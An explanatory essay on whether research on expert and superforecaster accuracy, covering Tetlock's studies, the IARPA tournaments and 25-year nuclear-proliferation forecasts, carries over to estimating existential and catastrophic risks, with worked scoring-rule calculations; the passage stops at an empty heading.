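# Do Findings About Expert Forecasting Accuracy Apply to Existential and Catastrophic Risks?

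## What did research on expert prediction find, and about which questions?

Since the mid-1980s, psychologists have asked political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and interested amateurs to put probabilities on elections, wars and growth rates, and have compared these forecasts with what happened. Two results from this work became famous. In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that specialists predict politics poorly. Ten years later, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described a group of people who predict it rather well.

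People now cite both results in arguments about human extinction, although neither project was about extinction. Estimating the probability of extinction may be an entirely different task from predicting political events such as elections. If it is, experts' record on political events is no reason to either dismiss or trust a virologist's or nuclear strategist's estimate of that probability.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, as when civilisation collapses and never recovers. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death short of extinction. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked forecasters about both kinds of risk, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, mentions a war between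 China and the United States that could kill 600 million people, at least ten times the toll of the Second World War. Such a war would still not meet the XPT's threshold, because 600 million is less than 10% of a world population of eight billion.

### Scoring a forecast

A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so researchers score many forecasts together. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the skill of giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to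 events that don't.

The *Brier score* rewards both. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* uses as the benchmark for an uninformed forecaster. Some researchers use an older version that adds up the squared gaps for all possible answers, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses this version, so the same 90% forecast would score 0.02 or 1.62.

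The *logarithmic score* depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a 0.01% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic penalties, using natural logarithms with the sign reversed so that lower is better, are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who had said zero would receive an infinite penalty.

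### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's volunteers were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting, and the project ran for about twenty years. Published accounts differ on how many forecasts they made. The journalist David Epstein, in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), counts 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count some 28,000 predictions. The figures fit together once one knows the format. A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each one from 0 to 10, as Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500. (The division is rough, since some questions had only two answers.)

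One question asked whether growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Others asked whether a ruling party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, or whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead. But Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones, which Tetlock scored only after 2022. The well-known results are therefore about events one to five years away.

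Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several alternatives. The average expert narrowly beat chance, the "dart-throwing chimp" that assigned equal probability to every answer. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins notes most retellings leave out. They did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, and much worse than formal statistical models. Experts forecasting in their own field also struggled to do better than experts from other fields.

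The experts' main fault was overconfidence. In a later interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when the experts were 90% confident, the event happened about 70% of the time. A review of *Superforecasting*, Gardner and Tetlock's later book, reports that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their sure things did not. The 15% figure is clearly relevant to extinction, since it concerns outcomes that experts had more or less ruled out. However, it comes from questions with only a few possible answers, one of which had to come true, so each answer would be right by chance a third or half of the time.

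In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the popular reading of Tetlock's book, writing that the study did not show experts' forecasts to be no better than those of "dart-tossing chimps". They write that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for British withdrawal from the European Union, had cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side. Tetlock and his colleagues add that the study did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile either, because it had no data directly on that question.

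The economist Bryan Caplan, as Collins reports, also objects that Tetlock's design made random guessing look better than it should. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which ruled out predictions such as growth of a million per cent. Caplan argues that the experts would have clearly beaten chance if Tetlock had included questions with obvious answers. This is a fair objection to the comparison with chance, but it doesn't affect the comparison with simple extrapolation, which is more useful for anyone choosing whom to consult.

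Accuracy also varied with how experts thought. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, who applied a single theory everywhere, and others foxes, who drew on many sources, doubted grand schemes and said "however" often. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and as a group they did worse than chance. Foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than extrapolation, though they lost their lead over hedgehogs when Tetlock had them work through branching scenarios. Foxes also revised their beliefs more after a surprise, moving about 59% of the distance that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

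Gardner and Tetlock observe that when something dramatic happens, there are usually hedgehogs who predicted it. Hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and whether their correct predictions justify these is a value judgement that an accuracy score cannot settle. This matters for catastrophes because someone who listens only to the forecasters with the best average scores will hear fewer false alarms, but may also miss a correct warning of a disaster.

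### The intelligence tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting competition among five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

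In the project's first year, the researchers also ran an experiment, randomly assigning volunteers to receive a 45-minute training module or no training, and to work alone, in teams or in a market. At the end of the year they took the five best performers from each of twelve conditions and placed them in five elite teams. These 60 people, about the top 2%, were the first *superforecasters*. Most were generalists with no professional knowledge of the events they forecast.

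Forecasters who score well one year by luck tend to fall back towards the average the next. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found no such decline among superforecasters in the second year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports some decline over the longer run, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Either way, most of their advantage was skill. Superforecasters also put in more effort, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

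Tetlock and colleagues report that over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals were IARPA's official control group, the competing research teams, and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded with access to classified information. The margin over the analysts was 25% or 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits this margin to the project's best method of combining forecasts, which gave extra weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Writers often cite the margin as a victory of superforecasters over experts, but the comparison is between statistical methods as well as people, so it is weaker evidence that a talented amateur will beat a specialist one on one.

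### Why the questions had middling probabilities

IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so its question writers aimed for events they judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria in 2013. Tetlock and colleagues give examples of questions that are too hard or too easy for this purpose. Whether the stock market will rise tomorrow is too hard, because almost nobody can do better than guess. Whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow is too easy, because everybody correctly says no and gets the same score. The design deliberately excluded catastrophes for this reason.

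The questions also closed quickly. In the first two years they stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. Forecasters could revise their answers as news came in, and they were much more accurate by the end. On the doubled version of the Brier score, superforecasters' average fell from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, while the average for untrained people working alone fell from 0.46 to 0.26.

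A question from 2011 shows how a surprise can affect scores. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate (how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods), and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, although training and teamwork improved accuracy across the tournament as a whole. The tournament had 199 questions over two years, enough to show who was better despite one upset, but a forecaster of extinction has no comparable set of other questions to offset a surprise.

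### Four ways in which extinction questions differ

Extinction questions differ from these in rarity, distance, lack of precedent and lack of feedback.

| | Tournament questions, 2011–2015 | Questions about human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Probability of about 10% to 90% | Disputed, but in any one year far below 10% |
| Distance | Usually one to six months | Often decades or a century |
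| Precedent | Often many similar past events | No past case among humans |
| Feedback | A score within months | None in time to learn from, and none at all if the answer is yes |

Being able to tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can judge rare events well enough to tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. Errors can also accumulate over longer periods. *Expert Political Judgment* found that both specialists and generalists were less accurate about events further in the future. Their accuracy fell at different rates for different subjects, so no single figure for the loss applies to all of them.

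The table makes precedent look more clear-cut than it is. Mellers and colleagues present the tournaments as a test of forecasting "unique events", and in a sense each event was unique, since Bashar al-Assad, for example, could be overthrown only once. But rulers fall quite often, so a forecaster could start from the record of other rulers in trouble. Such a record is a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and the project's training module taught people to look for one. For human extinction, the closest possible reference classes are extinctions of other species, lost civilisations and past disasters that killed only some of humanity, and people disagree about which of them is relevant.

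The lack of feedback may be the most serious of the four. Psychologists have found good calibration in meteorologists forecasting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. Mellers and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that all of these people, like the volunteers in the tournament, got clear, repeated feedback on their performance. People who estimate extinction risks never get such feedback, so although they may be well calibrated, they can't have become so through practice.

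### Two claims about transfer

*Transfer* means that accuracy or inaccuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. People who apply this research to extinction often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that experts' failures transfer, so estimates of extinction from *domain experts* (people with professional knowledge of the subject) deserve little weight. The second is that superforecasters' successes transfer, so their estimates deserve more weight than anyone else's.

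There is a decent case that the failures Tetlock found in expert prediction also apply to catastrophic risks. Political experts did badly on events they had spent their careers watching, with new outcomes every year, and it would be odd if experts did better where there are no outcomes to observe. But Tetlock studied politics and economics, and other subjects are not all equally uncertain. Gardner and Tetlock consider the probabilities of earthquakes far better known than those of recessions or revolutions. By the same reasoning, Tetlock's study should lower confidence in estimates of nuclear war, which depends on government decisions, much more than in an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid impact.

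Even where the failures do carry over, they don't show whether to raise or lower an estimate. Tetlock's experts called things impossible too often, which suggests that very low estimates of extinction risk are too low. But Bright Line Watch found that political scientists overestimated the chance of damaging events in American democracy. Even specialists in American politics, the least pessimistic subfield, were too high by almost 20 percentage points. Anyone who rejects the experts' estimate must still assume some probability when deciding what to spend on preventing a disaster, and the undergraduates in Tetlock's study predicted less accurately than the experts.

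The superforecasters' skill extended across different areas of politics. Kokotajlo notes that people who did well on one region, format or length of question tended to do well on others, which suggests a single general ability. Superforecasters started from past frequencies, sought out contrary views and revised often, all of which are good habits for most questions. They were also ahead from the first week, before there was much news to react to.

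However, some of what made these forecasters accurate is of little help with questions about extinction. Frequent revision helps when news keeps arriving and the deadline is near. A score can improve from 0.25 to 0.07 in the last week before a question closes, but a question about the year 2100 is decades from that point. The researchers themselves claim little about such questions. In 2019, Mellers and colleagues warned that findings from one domain may not carry over to others. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody had tested whether their methods of selection and training produce teams that can cope with *tail events*, which are very improbable and often very damaging. They saw sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of those methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and said that neither they nor their critics knew at what point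 it disappears.

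## Does forecasting skill last over decades?

Distance is the only one of the four differences that researchers can study simply by waiting. While collecting the forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also asked two small groups, one in 1988 and one in 1997, about events up to 25 years away. Tetlock and colleagues scored these forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022. They admit that the long-range questions were never a priority because few people had expected to find any skill at that range.

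### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

The 1988 group had 13 members, four of whom had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 experts on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries) and nine on borders and secession, and some people were in both categories. The 1997 experts rated their own expertise, but could claim it only if they had written on the subject. The non-experts were well-educated generalists.

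Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most candidates were countries such as Iran, Japan and Brazil. The 1997 group also judged 40 cases in which a region might secede or a border might move, including Canada, Sudan, Russia and Ukraine, and China and Taiwan. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

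Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because, like IARPA's question writers, they wanted to avoid questions that were too hard, such as who would be American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. Over 25 years, five of the 42 proliferation questions came true (12%), as did nine of the 40 border questions (23%). The five came from only three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups made forecasts about them. The study therefore tests forecasting over long periods but hardly tests forecasting of rare events, since a 12% probability would not have been unusual in the intelligence tournaments.

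The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One assigned every event a probability of zero, which amounts to predicting that nothing will change. The other assigned each event the frequency later observed for that type of question, so every 25-year proliferation question got 12%. No forecaster in 1988 could have known that figure, which makes the second rule a demanding benchmark.

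| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Proliferation: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
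| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Proliferation experts clearly beat non-experts, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the experts were better at discrimination, or telling which countries to worry about. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

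On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a gap well within chance. Error also grew about two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation the further ahead people forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of proliferation is better, because physicists and engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable account of what makes a border move. If they are right, the value of an expert's forecast about a catastrophic risk depends more on how well anyone understands the risk's causes than on how many years ahead the forecast looks.

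### Did the experts cry wolf?

People who study a danger for a living have a motive to exaggerate it, as sceptics of extinction estimates often point out. Tetlock and colleagues expected some exaggeration in the proliferation forecasts. Forecasters overestimated proliferation by about six percentage points over 25 years, but experts did so by less than non-experts (four points against six). When experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts also missed fewer of the countries that did get the bomb. Both groups slightly underestimated how much borders would change.

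This is decent evidence that studying a danger doesn't always lead people to overestimate it. But proliferation experts had seen several countries start weapons programmes, and some abandon them, so they could use those cases to correct their fears.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study had only fifteen proliferation experts, who volunteered for a hurried exercise. A more serious limit is that only three countries changed status. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate data points, but a forecaster who was right about North Korea at ten years was probably right at 25 too. The researchers checked whether the experts' advantage came from giving low probabilities to easy cases such as Sweden. They report that the experts still did better when only the three countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases, and also when the researchers added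 Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya.

The answer scale is the main obstacle to applying the results to very unlikely events. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. When some complained, the researchers told them to put zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a zero could mean one chance in a million or one in 25. The rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but because of it the study cannot show whether anyone can tell one small probability from another.

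Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to later years. On borders, both groups' projected error rises to the level of always answering 50% just after the 50-year mark. On proliferation, the experts' projected error is still below that level after a century. But always answering 50% is a very poor way to forecast uncommon events, so beating it is only weak evidence of skill. It gets an error score of 0.25, whereas always predicting no change scored 0.12 on proliferation over 25 years.

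### Rescoring for events that nearly happened

A forecaster can also look accurate because of how events happened to turn out. To see how much the experts' lead depended on such luck, Tetlock and colleagues considered which countries could plausibly have had a different nuclear status by 2022. The only alternative they judged at least moderately plausible was that Iran had obtained the bomb.

They then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had been a nuclear power from 2008. The experts' lead grew only from 0.40 to 0.43. This lead is the average gap between the two groups' scores, divided by how much the gap varied from question to question. In a more drastic version, they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers. Everyone's scores became much worse, and the lead shrank to 0.36. The experts' success on proliferation therefore doesn't seem to depend on one lucky outcome.

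Proliferation experts scored better than non-experts on nuclear war only because no attack took place. In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. The experts scored 0.01 and the non-experts 0.06, where lower is better. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. If the first use had come between 2007 and 2022, the experts would still have scored worse, but by less (0.40 against 0.37).

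Tetlock and colleagues describe this as a matter of logic, which no later study could overturn. Experts who consider an event less likely than other people do will look worse if it happens and better if it doesn't. In the 1997 group, people who thought nuclear deterrence was robust and saw fewer close calls in the Cold War gave lower probabilities of war and got better scores, but those scores don't show that they were right about deterrence.

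If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 25 years from 1997 to 2022 would still have been about 28% (0.95^25). A forecaster who knew the true risk would have put the chance of war by 2022 at 72% and, because no war happened, received a Brier score of 0.52. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody can tell whether the annual risk in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller.

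Decades of survival are evidence against very high estimates. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of 25 peaceful years would be less than 0.5%. But those decades help very little in choosing between estimates of 1% and 0.01% a year, and many disputes about catastrophic risk are over gaps of that size.

### How risk accumulates

Forecasts over decades also require people to turn a risk per year into a risk per century. If the chance of an event is *f* in each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

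P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The formula starts from the chance that nothing happens. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one is 99% in any single year and 0.99^100, or 36.6%, over a hundred years. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore 63.4%.

Very few people reason this way. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2008) describes a study in which the psychologist James Doyle told people the yearly chance that a natural disaster would damage their house and asked for the chance over periods of up to 50 years. Nobody used the correct formula. About one person in six didn't realise that the chance of at least one disaster rises with time, and the most common method among the rest was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which led some people to probabilities above 100%.

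*Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) shows that adding up separate risks gives almost exactly the right answer as long as the total stays below about 20%. For a risk of 0.01% a year, multiplying by 100 gives 1% over a century, while the exact formula gives 0.995%. Adding is therefore accurate enough for most estimates of extinction from natural causes. The damaging mistake is to average the yearly risks, or to start from the figure for one year and barely adjust it. Averaging a 0.01% yearly risk gives 0.01% for the century, which is too low by a factor of almost a hundred.

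Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrative visualizations* that people underestimate cumulative risks on average, although the average may combine some people who estimate far too low with others who estimate slightly too high. They add that people tend to find the correct totals implausible and so distrust them. An audience may therefore see a forecaster who compounds risks correctly as alarmist.

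The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war included 50- and 100-year horizons, so they allow a rough check. The table compares each group's average answers with the figures implied by compounding its ten-year average at a constant rate.

| Chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts' answers | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
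| Compounded from their ten-year answer | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Non-experts' answers | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Compounded from their ten-year answer | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' answers are close to the formula, while the non-experts' rise much too slowly. Tetlock and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in forecasts about individual countries. People who gave a probability of 10% or more for the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for later periods, and proliferation experts came closest to compounding correctly.

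Some of this has innocent explanations. A forecaster may expect the danger to fall over time, which makes a constant rate the wrong assumption. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the long-run risk for a given average. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is half of 87%, or about 43%, well below the 63.4% that a constant 1% would give. For a similar reason, when a group disagrees widely, as the non-experts did, compounding its average forecast overstates the long-run risk its members should have given.

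The table also shows that a good record makes little difference here, because the two groups' estimates for the century are only two points apart. The experts had been more accurate about proliferation and more consistent about cumulative risk, which would be a reason to prefer their estimate.

### Other long-range records

The 1988 and 1997 forecasts attract so much attention partly because there is little other evidence. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more. The work was done for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. The main finding was that very little can be learned from these exercises.

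Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others are precise but hard to check. One 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two sources that might confirm it disagree, and one counts only people 15 and older. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so there is no way to measure their calibration. Usually nobody had made a simple forecast of the same events for comparison. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

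Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, and in 2023 added a note pointing readers to the newly scored 25-year forecasts. The review also points out that experts' accuracy in the earlier results fell towards chance but did not reach it after five years, contrary to a common belief. The drop was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed on first hearing the claim.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic. His *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on an exercise in which the research firm Arb graded predictions about events at least 30 years ahead, taken from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Excluding ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014,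 but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky considers this hit rate respectable for casual remarks by novelists, and it counts against the view that the distant future is completely unknowable. But a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Arb's graders had to judge for themselves how surprising each prediction had been, and Heinlein was right on only 1 in 17 of the harder ones. One of his safer predictions was that humanity would not go extinct. That has held up so far, but it doesn't show whether the risk was negligible or considerable.

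In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019, which allow a crude comparison of accuracy over ten and twenty years. The predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. Among those for 2019, Karnofsky notes, the wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one. The later predictions may also have been bolder, so the longer time horizon may not explain the whole drop. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites an analysis showing that predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, become less accurate as questions run for longer. Dickens takes this as a reason to distrust forecasts of existential risk, even from people who are good at predicting elections. However, the longer-running questions may simply be harder.

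The XPT will eventually provide better data, because its organisers asked the same people about several dates. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters did worse on these than a rule predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Tetlock's proliferation experts also failed to beat this rule at five years, and did so only at ten and 25, once some countries had tested a bomb. Skill at forecasting slow or uncommon changes may therefore be undetectable until enough of them have happened. The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts.

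## Can a track record show who is right about very small probabilities?

The XPT's questions will keep resolving for decades, so its organisers may eventually learn who is better at forecasting slow trends. It is harder to see how anyone could learn who is better at telling one chance in a thousand from one in a million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 Normal Tech essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nobody can learn this. The essay is about human extinction caused by AI, but this part of its argument applies to any rare event.

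Suppose forecaster A puts a risk at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. A's estimate may still be the worse one, because A could have earned that record on everyday events with moderate probabilities while overestimating rare events by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that no scoring rule penalises such overestimation enough for a track record to reveal it.

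They republished the essay in Normal Tech in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels.

### Forecasters F and G

The essay supports its claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so G reports a 0.2% chance as 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different sets of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under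 the Brier score, while IARPA's tournament had about 500. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

A footnote gives their working, but only as orders of magnitude. The fuller calculation that follows is not theirs.

F's and G's forecasts differ only when the true probability *p* is below 1%, which is true of one question in a hundred. On those questions, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by the square of the difference between their forecasts, (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033. Under the logarithmic score, the average gap is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025.

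Luck affects the scores far more than this. The variance of F's score from one question to the next (the usual measure of spread) is about 0.039 under the Brier score and 0.25 under the logarithmic score. G's is almost the same. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their averages, so the number of questions each must answer is

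N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / gap²

This gives about 1.9 trillion questions for the Brier score and 2.2 billion for the logarithmic score. The essay's Brier figure is about right, but its logarithmic figure is about twenty times too low. The footnote drops the constants and assumes a variance of about 0.1 for both scores. Correcting this makes the essay's case look even stronger.

### What happens when both answer the same questions

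The requirement runs to trillions or billions of questions mainly because F and G answer different ones. Most of the luck in their scores comes from events with middling probabilities, on which they would have given identical forecasts. Tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. If F and G both say 40%, they get the same score whatever happens, so luck on that question cancels out. Asking both the same questions lowers the requirement to about 100,000 questions under either score.

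Organisers could cut it further by leaving out the 99% of questions on which F and G agree. Suppose the true chances range evenly from 0 to some small number *q*, and G always says *q*. Under the logarithmic score, the average gap per question is then about *q*/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about *q*/4. The number of questions is

N = 1.645² × (*q*/4) / (*q*/4)² ≈ 11/*q*

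The Brier score gives about 8/*q*, so 10/*q* is a fair rule of thumb for both. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical tournament in which forecasters predict every month whether each of the world's roughly 195 countries will suffer some rare misfortune, which makes 2,340 questions a year.

| True chances range from 0 to | Questions needed | Time at 2,340 questions a year |
|---|---|---|
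| 1% | 1,000 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 4 years |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 43 years |
| One in a million | 10 million | 4,300 years |

In every row, about five of the events should happen before the contest ends, because there are 10/*q* questions and the average chance is *q*/2. (With so few events the formula is only approximate, and the exact requirement is somewhat higher.) Comparing forecasters on rare events therefore means waiting for several of those events to happen. That is practical for misfortunes that strike some country every year, but impossible for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave no one to score the forecasts.

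If forecaster A gives a 1% chance to each event in a class where the true chance is one in a million, then almost certainly none of 300 such events will happen. A's forecasts imply only a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300), so a few hundred questions would be enough to reveal the error. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that overestimates of rare events can never be detected. But A may overestimate only the chance of extinction, and questions about coups or floods would not reveal that, however many were asked.

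Telling real forecasters apart is also harder than these calculations suggest. Neither forecaster knows the true chances, so the gap between two good forecasters may be much smaller than the gap between F and G. Rare misfortunes also come in clusters. A regional war or a financial crash can hit twenty countries in the same month, and those twenty results provide little more information than one.

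### The cost of saying zero

The logarithmic score penalizes underestimating a rare event's probability more than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true chance is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, the expected extra penalty is about 0.01 per question. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says one in a million, it is about 0.08, eight times as large, although both forecasts are off by a factor of 10,000. A forecast of zero for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, so the proliferation forecasts of 1988 and 1997, most of which were zeros, would be unusable under this score.

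Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry inflates estimates of extinction risk. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and they say that a forecaster who is unsure of a probability does best by choosing the higher end of the range. The Brier score has no such asymmetry, because it penalises both of the errors above by about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote that even under the logarithmic score, the best answer is the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible.

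That average can still look high. Someone might think a risk lies between one in a million and 1%, with every order of magnitude in between equally likely. The middle of that range is one in 10,000, but the average is about 0.11%, eleven times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may better match what people mean by their "true belief". However, 0.11% is the probability that follows from this person's uncertainty. If they faced many risks with the same uncertainty, and that uncertainty was well judged, about 0.11% of the risks would come true, so the scoring rule doesn't distort the forecast by rewarding that answer.

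A single event that a forecaster had called impossible is enough to show that the forecaster underestimated its probability, but it takes a long run of events that don't happen to show that a forecaster's probabilities were too high.

### Forecasts that are wrong only in the tail

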